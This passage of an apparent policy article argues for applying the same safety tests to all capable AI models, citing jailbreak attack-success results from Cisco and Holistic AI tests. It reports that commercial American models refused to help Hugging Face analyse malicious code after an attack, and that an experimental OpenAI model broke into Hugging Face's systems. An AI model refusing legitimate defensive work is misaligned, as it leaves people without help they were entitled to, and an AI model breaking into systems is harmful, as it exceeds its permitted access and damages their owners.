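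An article in Just Security proposes applying the same safety tests to every capable model, wherever it comes from, and allowing those that pass onto the American market. The article says that treating Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as acceptable is a "smokescreen for protectionism". Anthropic also supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, though it wants separate measures to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs.

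A rule that applied the same safety test to every model would affect different models than a rule based on country of origin. If officials had set a maximum attack success rate of 90% on Cisco's test in early 2025, both R1 and Llama 3.1 would have failed. A ban on Chinese models would have excluded only R1. By late 2025, such a ban would also have excluded MiniMax M2, one of the two models that resisted every jailbreak in Holistic AI's test.

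Officials would also have to decide how often they want models to refuse requests. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial American models to help analyse the attack. They refused to examine some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. A test that rewards every refusal would have counted those refusals in the American models' favour.
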